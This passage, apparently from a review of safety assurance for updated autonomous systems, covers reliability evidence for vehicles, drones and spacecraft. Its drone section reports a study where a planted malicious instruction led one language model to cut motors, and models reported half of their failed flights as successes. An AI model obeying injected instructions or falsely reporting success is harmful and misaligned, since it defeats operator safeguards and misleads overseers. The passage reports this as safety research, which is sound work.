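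The same mathematics applies when the system stays fixed and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and must now drive in summer, when the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can stand in for about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

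All these calculations need good records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a danger. They find that logs that record only that a failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. After an intervention, someone must also reconstruct what would have happened without it, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The farm drone's log should therefore record the software version, the conditions and the type of each failure.

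If twenty drones log a total of 2,000 hours in the same calm month, those hours provide less evidence than 2,000 independent hours would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubt about independence in the reliability calculation.

For airliners, the starting beliefs would have to be extremely strong, even with conservative inference. But a regulator does not need confidence in a whole fleet's lifetime on the first day. Rushby explains that if assessors are at least 90% confident that the software has no faults, they can make useful conservative predictions for up to about ten times the failure-free hours already flown. The farm drone's team could use 200 hours of flight tests to support the fleet's first 2,000 hours in service, then use those hours to support a longer period.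 This works while the software stays the same. After each update, the team has to consider again whether the earlier evidence still applies.

### Drones commanded by a model that someone else trains

An operator may not control when a system changes. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let large language models fly small drones by sending commands such as "take off" to a server. Outside companies trained most of the models and run them on their own computers, so the drone's developer cannot inspect or control the training. EASA's draft guidance would treat such a model as an off-the-shelf component and bar it from any function whose failure could cause more than a slight loss of safety.

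Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as untrusted and have the server check every command it sends. In 110 simulated trials, they told the models to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. The models declined 48 times, the server blocked the command the other 62 times, and no drone left the area.

A safeguard that relied on the model did worse. The server required the model to return a one-time code before it would cut the motors. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the input, one model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the drone was on the ground each time. The same model refused every time when its reasoning mode was on. Because changing one setting reversed the result, an operator should treat even a settings change as a new version.

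The study also shows how hard regression testing would be. The researchers repeated 17 flights that had passed, with no intended change to the model, and only 14 passed again. One new failure after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update made the model worse, and a team would have to run each stored case many times. The team also could not rely on the model's own reports of success. Of 1,037 scored flights, 124 failed, and the model reported 62 of those as successes.

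As with other runtime assurance, the evidence for the boundary check can carry over to a new model, but each model needs its own evidence that it can complete its missions. The 62 blocked commands are a small sample, and the researchers wrote and ran all the tests themselves. They also found and fixed faults in the safety checks during the study, so the server needs its own reassessment whenever it changes.

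### Learning on board a spacecraft

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) expect spacecraft to move towards continued learning in stages. At first, engineers train a network on the ground and leave it fixed in orbit. Later, they keep training it on the ground with new data and send up periodic updates. Eventually the spacecraft may itself train the network.

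One team tested a fixed network that points a small satellite's sensor while keeping it away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor and eight with more of the satellite's hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the pointing commands, which the team could correct before flight. The satellite's behaviour in orbit closely matched the ground tests.

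A separate watchdog program used the network's internal values to predict whether the satellite would meet its pointing requirement. The prediction began to worsen about 900 seconds into the test, giving nearly six minutes' warning before the satellite turned away to avoid the Sun and stopped meeting the requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues intend their framework for fixed networks and for updates from the ground. They say that verifying continuous learning in orbit will need additional techniques, and they expect safety to depend heavily on watchdogs and on limits that override the network. But engineers fitted this watchdog to the internal values of one trained network. If the network kept learning, the meaning of those values could change, and the team would have to reassess the watchdog too.
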